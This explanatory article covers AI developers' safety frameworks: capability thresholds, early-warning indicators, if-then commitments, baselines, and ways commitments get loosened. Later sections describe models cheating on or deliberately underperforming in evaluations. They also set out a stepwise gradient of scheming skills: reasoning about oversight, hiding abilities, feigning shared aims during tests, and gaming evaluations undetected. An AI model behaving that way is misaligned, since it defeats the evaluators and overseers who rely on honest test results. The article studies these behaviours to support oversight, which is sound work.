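# Pre-committed thresholds and early-warning indicators in AI capability evaluation

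## What thresholds, early-warning indicators and advance commitments are

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, and speeding up AI research. Since 2023, a number of these companies have also published safety frameworks. In its framework, a company states which abilities would concern it, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. It may strengthen safeguards, delay a release or halt training. The frameworks have different titles (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework) and differ considerably in how much they commit companies to do.

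The rules come before the results because a company that waits for a dangerous model before planning its response may plan too late. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that defences against the gravest kinds of misuse can take a long time and a lot of money to build. It also warns that safety decisions may become more ad hoc without thresholds set beforehand.

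### From a feared harm to a required response

The following example, in which the developer and all figures are invented, shows how thresholds, early-warning indicators and advance commitments fit together. A developer worries that its next model might let a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. Real developers share this worry. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, for example, includes a threshold for models that enable an amateur to mount attacks severe enough to disrupt critical national infrastructure.

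The developer starts with a harm it fears, such as a person with no training in computer security breaking into a regional water utility and shutting it down for several days. It then works out what a model would have to contribute for that to happen. In 2024, Google reasoned that severe attacks on important targets take skill and effort at every stage, and that a model good at programming and using software tools could get an amateur past the difficult stages.

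The developer uses that analysis to set a capability threshold, a level of ability, described in advance, at which it will judge that a model needs stronger safeguards or a halt. Here, the model reaches the threshold if, with its help, a person with no security training can take over the control systems of a utility with ordinary defences within a month.

The Frontier Model Forum compares capability thresholds with limits on computing power and limits on risk. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger, because better methods can produce a risky model with less of it and some very large models are harmless. A risk limit sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. AI has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate that probability. Capability is easier to measure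 than risk and more closely tied to harm than computing power is. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, although these leave out how people will use a model after release.

Nobody can test the threshold directly, since that would mean asking novices to attack a water utility. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, discusses the same problem for chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators there use stand-ins, ranging from laboratory exercises with harmless substitutes to sets of questions about biology. Most of the stand-ins in use are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to manage the real thing, but one that does well may or may not.

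The developer in the example chooses forty simulated break-ins, each about half a day's work for a professional, which the model attempts alone. The number it completes is an early-warning indicator, a measurement that should change before a model reaches the capability threshold, while the developer still has time to act. The number means little unless the testers try hard to get the model's best performance, using prompting, tools, extra training and computing time. Evaluators call this elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a capable model look safe.

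The developer next sets an alert threshold, the score that triggers closer testing or preparation. It estimates that a model able to guide a novice through a whole attack would complete at least 32 of the forty break-ins, and it sets the alert threshold lower, at 20. The distance between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is the safety buffer, which has to allow for measurement error and for the progress models make between tests. Anthropic (2023) expressed the buffer in effective compute in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company planned to test at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could continue safely during the tests.

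The next model completes 23. At that score, the developer must investigate further, but the model is not yet over the capability threshold. The developer recruits sixty volunteers with no security background, gives half of them the model, and has everyone spend a month attacking a replica of a utility's network. Four of the thirty volunteers with the model take over the controls, and none of those without it do.

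Whether these results trigger a response depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule requires a response only when the model has clearly shown the ability that the threshold describes, a reasonable person could decide against one, since twenty-six of the thirty failed. But the same person would have to respond if the rule requires it unless the evidence is strong enough to say that the model is below the threshold, a judgement that evaluators call a rule-out. OpenAI took this more cautious approach in August 2026 with a model called Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model at that level.

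The developer also decided in advance how it would respond. It will not release the model until two safeguards are ready. First, outside specialists must have tried and failed to get usable help with an attack from the version that customers will use. Second, the developer must keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where criminal groups are unlikely to reach them, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model and train away its refusals.

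### If-then commitments

The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the general form of such a rule: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to put them in place. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recounts that a 2024 policy paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others recommended such rules, calling them "if-then commitments".

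Part of the political appeal of advance commitments is that someone who expects dangerous models within a year and someone who never expects them can sign the same one. The sceptic can agree because they think it will require little beyond some testing. Advance commitments also help with planning, since a company that expects a capability in two years knows roughly when its security has to be ready. Karnofsky recommends them for harms that a developer can prevent in advance, and thinks that harms which build up through many small incidents may call for watching and reacting instead.

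A developer may make an if-then commitment that names the capability and the response but leaves open the most contentious part, namely which test counts, how hard the testers must try, and who interprets the result. Full pre-commitment means fixing the threshold, the test, the decision rule and the consequence before the results are in. This is difficult in a young field, and the Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among its open questions.

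### How safety frameworks came about

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose writers included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, clearly sets out the idea of testing as early warning. It urges developers to study weaker models, both earlier ones and small experimental ones, before training a stronger one, and to forecast from them what the stronger model will be able to do. The paper recommends delaying a training run, or pausing one already under way, if the results are sufficiently worrying. It hedges on whether results should be binding, saying that evaluations would "inform (or bind)" the important decisions.

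In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a voluntary policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. The policy drew on work by Paul Christiano and the evaluation group ARC Evals (later METR). Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, defined level 3, and committed to defining level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to secure them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the original promise as one not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels.

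OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. According to the Carnegie primer, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below with their safeguards counted, and could continue developing only those at high or below. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the grades to two, High and Critical. Models at High need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models at Critical also need them during development. In 2024, Google introduced "early warning evaluations", each with a pass condition that would flag when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. Google did not tie particular safeguards to particular thresholds, but would draw up a response plan once a model had triggered the warning.

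In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. They committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, monitoring how close their models came to those thresholds, and, in the extreme, not developing or deploying a model whose risks they could not keep below them. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities in seven.

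California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, and their effectiveness as uncertain. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had reached a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. These cases show companies acting on a warning by releasing a model with more safeguards, but they are weaker evidence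 of what a company would do if its rule required it to stop. Outsiders have had little chance to check compliance, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists.

Developers also keep revising the documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.1. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

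### Three ways to loosen a commitment

Revision is normal in such a young field, and the early frameworks provided for it. But some revisions weaken a commitment. A developer can do this by changing the threshold, what it must do when a model crosses it, or what counts as evidence that a model has crossed it.

The invented developer could move its threshold by replacing "a utility with ordinary defences" with "a well-defended utility", so that a model that would have crossed the old threshold stays below the new one. It could also weaken its response by promising to monitor customers instead of bringing in outside specialists. Both changes alter published sentences, so a reader who compares the two versions will find them. The developer can make that less likely by leaving a change out of the changelog or announcement where readers would expect to see it, which makes it a quiet revision.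 Readers also need a specific original commitment to compare with the new one. Google's 2024 framework left the choice of safeguards to a later plan, so readers can't use it to check whether the company has since weakened its response.

A developer can change the evidence it uses without changing the framework's wording. It might replace its forty break-ins with harder ones, raise the alert score from 20 to 28, or give its testers two days for elicitation instead of two weeks. It might also ask whether the model has demonstrated the ability, instead of whether the ability can be ruled out. Four successes out of thirty would then be a reason to go ahead with the release instead of a reason to hold it. A change is a reinterpretation when the developer applies the same wording in a new way.

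Changes of this kind are the hardest for outsiders to see. Much of what decides a case is in test suites, internal protocols and staff judgement, and it reaches the public, if at all, in a report on a particular model after the company has decided. Evaluators also have good reasons to replace tests. The answers may have been in a model's training data, or a test may be saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or rules anything out. A new test therefore proves nothing by itself. An outsider would need to know whether the old test would have given a different result, and usually has neither the test nor the access to the model to find out.

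New evidence can also push towards caution. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic judged that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic's 2023 policy shows that an honest correction to a test can be hard to distinguish from a loosening of it. If a model triggered a warning and the company lacked the safeguards for the next level, it would pause training and examine whether the test had been "overly conservative". If the test had been, and the company confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of risk, Anthropic could build new tests and resume training. The staff who had just seen a model trigger the warning would therefore decide whether the test was too sensitive. But the policy also required the company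 to update the published document before resuming training, so readers would at least have a chance to learn that the tests had changed.

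## Writing a threshold that can be tested

The vaguer a threshold's wording, the more room a developer has to reinterpret it later. A rule against "dangerous biological knowledge" would cover most university biology textbooks, so a company could apply it to every model or to none. A testable threshold specifies the person who might do harm, the step they cannot complete today, the help that would let them complete it, and the tools evaluators use as a baseline for measuring that help.

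### From the harm to the wording

In a passage that METR reproduces, Google DeepMind says it first analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. It then defines each Critical Capability Level, its name for a capability threshold, as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to complete such a path. If a threshold required more than this minimum, a model could cause the harm without reaching it.

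The steps are clearest for biological weapons, because the large developers have settled on nearly the same threshold. The six companies' wordings in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) all set essentially the same test, which is whether the model can significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have.

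Much of a threshold depends on which actor it names. A model that explains laboratory technique gives little help to a state weapons programme, which already employs microbiologists, but it may give a novice knowledge they lack. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore wrote separate thresholds for skilled actors, but the Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to unskilled ones.

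The next part of the threshold is the obstacle the model would remove. The Forum divides the work into devising a threat, acquiring materials and equipment, designing and formulating the weapon, and releasing it, and recommends testing whether a model helps with each. Someone with no laboratory experience might follow a published procedure until an experiment fails, and then have no idea why. The decisive help for that person would be the kind of troubleshooting an experienced colleague gives. An attack might still be out of the novice's reach, because advice alone does not provide a laboratory or dangerous materials. The Forum therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to trigger further assessment or safeguards.

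The hardest part of a threshold to write is specifying how much help counts. All six companies use words like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean. A drafter could replace them with a quantity, such as the share of novices who finish the task, the weeks they take, or the money they spend.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves thresholds for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts capabilities that don't meet all these conditions, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do during tests, on a separate list for research. The measurability condition keeps the thresholds testable, but a grave risk can go without one because nobody has yet built a good test for it.

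### What to compare the model with

How much a model helps can only be measured against a baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's evaluators, as of May 2025, used the online resources of 2023. Amazon compared its models with the research and tools publicly available at the time.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory exercise with the tools of 2021, and each new generation of models raises that number by 8. The third generation adds 24 percentage points compared with 2021, but only 8 compared with the second generation. If a developer set its threshold at 15 points above the best tool already on the market, no generation would reach it, not even the sixth, with which more than half of the novices succeed.

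A fixed year prevents this but becomes harder to use over time, because testers who want a 2021 control group must take away tools that any real attacker would have. The Frontier Model Forum sees merit in fixed baselines but doubts that they will work in the long run, and it treats the choice of baseline as an open question. The choice is difficult partly because a fixed baseline measures how much easier the harm has become since AI models arrived, while a moving one measures how much a particular release adds. A company deciding whether its safeguards are strong enough needs the fixed baseline, because the world is more dangerous when every available model helps novices than when none does.

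Some evaluators compare the model with experts instead, for example by grading its answers to long biology questions against those of specialists. This suits a threshold about replacing an expert, but it is not enough to test a threshold about novices, because a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to carry out a correct answer in the lab.

### Compute, risk, outcomes and capability

A developer can avoid these choices by setting a limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who knows the hardware can calculate how long it would take to reach that total. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 145 days. The developer knows before training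 starts whether the rule will apply, and no one can argue that the testers didn't try hard enough. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required companies to run particular evaluations or report particular capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute useful at best as a first filter for deciding which models to examine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal compliance, uses compute thresholds from the law to determine which models the rules cover, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

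In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another general measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for thresholds that all laboratories would share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p_i to the word fragment that actually came next at each of N positions, its perplexity is

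exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and does not depend on any particular threat, but it is only a distant indicator of harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also acknowledged that laboratories cannot easily compare their values and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that cites TechCrunch. Missing those gains is a serious problem for a safety rule, because a model that reasons longer can become more dangerous while its perplexity stays the same. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which came from its internal code.

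Risk thresholds are the closest to what people care about. They need both a harm and an acceptable probability, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no company that states both. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI names more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. Neither gives an acceptable probability. Besides the missing record of failures, another obstacle, according to the Forum, is that setting one involves disputes about values that one company should not settle alone. Even a rough figure would be useful, though, because a developer that sets a capability threshold has already accepted some level of risk below it, and publishing the figure would let others argue with it.

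Meta starts by listing catastrophes it wants to prevent, then describes scenarios that could lead to them and asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" one. Unlike a fixed test, the scenarios stay useful as models change. But the word "uniquely" ties the threshold to a moving baseline, because Meta's model no longer meets it once a competitor's model offers the same help.

Capability thresholds remain the usual compromise, and they leave someone to decide which test results amount to the capability.

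### Four published wordings

The table summarizes one threshold from each of four developers. Anthropic's uses the May 2025 wording of a policy that the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0 of its framework, as METR recorded it in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Comparison | Words open to two readings |
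|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or run a novel attack from start to finish | None stated | "many", "hardened", "critical", "without human intervention", "novel" |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 | "significantly", "basic technical backgrounds" |
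| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | "reference scenarios", "expected harm at severe scale" |
| xAI, benchmark-based criteria | Reach set results on quantitative measures | Depends on the benchmark | "may utilize" |

According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*, OpenAI placed a second model at the Critical level in October 2026, still using the April 2025 wording of a framework it was rewriting. A model qualifies if, given tools, it can produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in real use, "without human intervention". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of using it. It is easy to check whether an exploit works,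 but "of all severity levels" could mean one exploit at each level overall or the full range in every system.

"Many" could mean three systems or thirty. SecurityWeek reported that Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and chained several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. One evaluator could count the browser and the operating system as critical systems, since hospitals and banks run on such software. Another could reserve the term for the hospitals' and banks' own systems, and would want more than two examples under either definition. Evaluators also need to decide how hardened a system must be, because OpenAI's lower threshold, High, already covers automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

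The alternative condition is met if the model, given only a "high level desired goal", can plan a novel attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. Security specialists could disagree about whether a new combination of familiar techniques counts as novel.

Readers have already interpreted this text differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 post that announced the classification, lists the two conditions and states that either is enough. The Reuters story published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* presented them as two abilities that a model must show together, with "minimal or no human involvement". On that reading, a model that could break into many systems but planned no novel attacks would escape the stricter safeguards. OpenAI also explained the condition about human intervention as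 "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to intervene occasionally, although the framework's wording would not.

Anthropic's wording is vague, but a note on method clarified part of it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's evaluators assumed attackers with funding, up to a year, full access to the model and no specialised expertise at the start. Testers can use those details to decide whom to recruit and for how long. But the details don't settle whether a biology graduate has a "basic technical background" or already has specialised expertise, and "significantly" still has no number. If the model raised the success rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, evaluators could disagree about whether the increase was significant, because the rate doubled but 98 percent of participants still failed.

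Google DeepMind's version uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, so earlier models do not shift it. "Expected harm" is harder to test because it means probability multiplied by damage, which makes the capability threshold partly an estimate of risk. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The expected harm rises by one death a year. An evaluator who thinks the attack must be severe would find the threshold crossed, but one who thinks the added expected harm must be severe would not. Both would first need the reference scenarios.

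Benchmarks ought to avoid such disputes, and METR notes that xAI and Magic rely on them more heavily than most developers do. Yet xAI's framework lists quantitative thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize". In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse credited xAI with naming its benchmarks but found that it had not decided which scores would trigger which responses. A benchmark criterion needs a test, a score and a consequence, because without a stated consequence, evaluators who agree on a model's score can still disagree about whether it requires any response.

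### How outside graders scored the wording

A study by Stelling and colleagues, published by SaferAI in December 2025, provides a check on whether these four examples are typical. The researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They graded each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8.

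For thresholds described in words, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50 percent and Google DeepMind scored 25 percent. Scores for numerical thresholds were much lower, with eight of the twelve companies at 10 percent or below. The researchers criticize most companies for using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. No company scored above 10 percent for numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers may get past a model's refusals. No company showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk below a stated limit. Google DeepMind came closest, with 50 percent, because it gave reasons for the level of security it attached to each capability.

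The researchers also criticise clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic adjust their safeguards when a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI can do this only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the competitor. Even so, these clauses make a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do, so its response to crossing a threshold can weaken even if the threshold stays fixed.

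These scores measure what a document contains, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that is far too high. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other graders have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI scored them almost equally. The finding about vague wording is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check the frameworks for the missing numbers.

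### Numbers and descriptions

Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility across models and contexts while the science is young. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. Unlike "score 80 percent on this quiz", a qualitative threshold such as "help a novice make a weapon" will still describe the right danger after models have mastered every current biology quiz.

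A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. Stelling and colleagues single out the speed criterion as a rare numerical threshold. It is easier to check because it mainly requires measuring time and agreeing on what counts as a generation, for which OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example. But by the time anyone can confirm it, AI research will have been running at five times its 2024 speed for months. OpenAI therefore labels it a lagging indicator and the research agent a leading one. The agent might appear early enough for people to act, but they would need to agree that it was superhuman.

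For its other thresholds, OpenAI combines descriptions with cutoff scores that it mostly doesn't publish. It runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that it decided beforehand would suggest a model may have crossed the line. The chapter that introduces them gives no figures, and the final determination also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An outsider can read that the model must not give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and can later read its test scores, but no published rule connects the two.

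The law can both encourage and discourage precise thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Publishing an exact number gives a regulator something to enforce, so a company may prefer vaguer wording.

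On balance, a published number seems worth having even when it measures the danger imperfectly, because a developer that departs from it has to explain why, and others can judge the explanation. If the threshold relies on a word like "significantly" instead, the developer can interpret that word more generously than it did last year without having to explain the change, and perhaps without noticing it.

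### A vague threshold rewritten

The part of OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold that concerns exploits could become testable as follows. The figures are invented.

> Before training ends, an outside body chooses twenty widely used products, including operating systems, browsers and industrial controllers, and keeps the list secret from the developer. Each product runs its current version with the maker's recommended security settings. The model receives a standard set of tools, $2,000 of computing time per product and one written instruction, and no person intervenes after that. The model reaches the threshold if it produces working exploits for previously unknown flaws in at least six products, including at least one flaw at each severity level from low to critical.

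The revised threshold replaces "many" with six out of twenty, defines "hardened" as the maker's recommended settings, and makes clear that "without human intervention" excludes even an occasional hint. Keeping the list secret makes it harder to train a model for the test. Two evaluators with the same log files should reach the same answer.

The rewritten threshold also leaves out a good deal. A model that breaks into six minor products crosses the line, but one that breaks into five stays below it even if those five run most of the world's servers. A model that needs $3,000 per product counts as safe, although a criminal group could easily pay the difference. As makers use AI to find and fix flaws in their products, a stronger model may score lower than a weaker one did a year earlier. The threshold also no longer covers novel attack strategies, because novelty is hard to count.

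A model could also score below the threshold by chance. If the twenty products were a random sample, a model able to break into 30 percent of all such products would still break into five or fewer about 42 percent of the time, so a score of five would not prove that a model is safe. OpenAI could reduce this problem by keeping its original sentence alongside the new one. Six exploits would then be enough to show that the model had crossed the threshold, but with any lower score the company would still have to show that the model did not meet the original description.

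## Choosing early-warning indicators

A model that meets the rewritten cybersecurity threshold can already break into widely used products, so its developer also needs early-warning indicators. Choosing them is difficult because almost every test score rises from one model to the next, and only a few of those increases are evidence that models are nearing the threshold.

### Five requirements

A good early-warning indicator moves before the harm is possible. Measurements that do this are leading indicators, while lagging indicators move only once the change is under way. For example, applications for building permits rise before a construction boom, and the number of finished houses rises after it has begun. The same measurement can be leading for one threshold and lagging for another. A model taking over an undefended test network is an early warning of attacks on well-defended companies,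 but comes too late to warn small firms with weak security.

The developer must also explain why a given score is evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold. In this case, the developer argued that a model able to guide a novice through a whole attack would itself complete at least 32 of the forty simulated break-ins. Outsiders can dispute that argument, and the developer can test parts of it.

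The indicator needs room to rise, because a test on which today's model scores 98 percent cannot show how much better the next one is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends tests that still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, regardless of their absolute scores.

An early-warning indicator should be quick to repeat, since a model's abilities can change between releases. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then a newer one, which did markedly better. A test that takes two months can easily miss such a change.

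Finally, neither the developer nor the model should be able to distort the result easily. A developer can train a model on material that resembles the test, sometimes without meaning to. A model can refuse to answer, cheat, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an automated review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that the model was probably not sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum suggests investigating unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones.

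These requirements are hard to meet together because most tests that a developer can run every week are only distantly related to the harm, and realistic tests are slow and expensive.

### Tripwires and limit evals

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes five conditions for choosing a "tripwire", his word for a capability threshold. A plausible account must connect the capability to a risk for society. The safeguards must be hard to build, since developers can adopt easy ones immediately. The potential damage without those safeguards must be very high, which he takes to mean a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The capability must be one that might emerge relatively soon. Its description must also be specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that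 anyone could in principle run and use for a decision within about a year.

Six candidates came out of this exercise.

| Tripwire: a model that can | Limit eval |
|---|---|
| Advise a nonexpert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt equally difficult but safe laboratory work, with and without the model |
| Raise a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to the level of top experts | People typical of second-tier programmes attempt safe tasks that normally need top specialists |
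| Raise such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Specialists use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and evaluators compare their rate of discovery with the usual one |
| Make professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Experts design an AI campaign and compare its cost per changed vote with that of advertising or canvassing |
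| Do the work of a leading AI company's research teams, or dramatically speed up AI progress | The model attempts tasks from real research jobs, or evaluators track whether progress is accelerating |

A developer that has described its limit eval can use it to justify cheaper tests, each of which quickly checks for something a model would have to do to pass that eval. As with the stand-ins for weapons work, a poor result on one of these tests is reassuring, but a good result shows only that the developer needs a harder test.

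A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the dangerous ability, because a controlled exercise is easier than the same task in the real world. But no practical test remains that could show this, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly.

One tripwire can also serve as an indicator for others. Karnofsky expects models to become capable of AI research before research in other fields, because developers train them for it, experiments give quick results and little of the work is physical. He therefore leaves out separate tripwires for areas such as robotics.

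He presents all of this as a sketch, without a detailed threat analysis for any of the six tripwires, and he considers the case for enormous damage weaker for the two cyber tripwires. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

### Skills a model needs first

A developer that accepts Karnofsky's scheme still has to find the things a model "would have to manage". *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, proposes a systematic way to find them. The method borrows from event trees, the diagrams nuclear engineers use to trace how one failure leads to another. It breaks a dangerous capability down into precursory capabilities, the simpler skills it requires. For example, a burglar who wants to empty a bank vault has to be able to pick locks,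 which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires hand-eye coordination. Pistillo and Stix arrange precursory capabilities in zones along a gradient that ends at a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The gradient begins with a model that can achieve goals and reason about itself, including about the fact that others can affect it. Next, the model can reason about specifically how people oversee it and how its goals differ from theirs. It can then work out that it is less likely to succeed if people discover those goals, and that it would need to evade or weaken their oversight. In the next zone, the model can act on this reasoning by pursuing goals covertly, hiding its abilities and pretending to share its developers'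 aims during tests. After that, it can do the same under strong oversight. At the far end, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing. The capabilities appear in this order because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a model cannot see a need to undermine oversight before it understands that others have power over it.

If a skill really is necessary, its absence is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. Developers can also test for the skill long before a model could fully demonstrate the dangerous capability. In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research propose using these precursor skills as finer triggers for companies' safety commitments. They want developers to report each one to a government AI safety institute when they first detect it, before release.

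It is hard to establish that a skill is necessary. A burglar who can't pick locks, for example, might bribe a guard. The Frontier Model Forum sees the same weakness in what it calls bottleneck assessments, which test for a skill that experts think a model would need before it could lead to severe harm. The experts may have picked the wrong skill, or an attacker may use one model for ideas and another to carry them out. Pistillo and Stix offer the scheming example only as an illustration and say a fuller version would be a network showing which skills depend on which.

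The middle of the gradient is the best place for an alert, because a model at that stage can reason about evading oversight but may not yet be good at doing it. Skills at the start are needed for so many harmless tasks that their appearance is little cause for alarm. For example, a model that completes long software projects can obviously achieve goals. Near the end, a model may be able to hide the skill that evaluators are looking for.

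### Knowledge tests and laboratory work

Knowledge benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, are the easiest early-warning indicators to run. A developer can run them in hours, repeatedly, even during training. By 2025, leading models outscored experts on several biology benchmarks, including ones about planning and troubleshooting experiments. It was reasonable to expect from those scores that novices with access to the models would do much better in a laboratory than novices without it.

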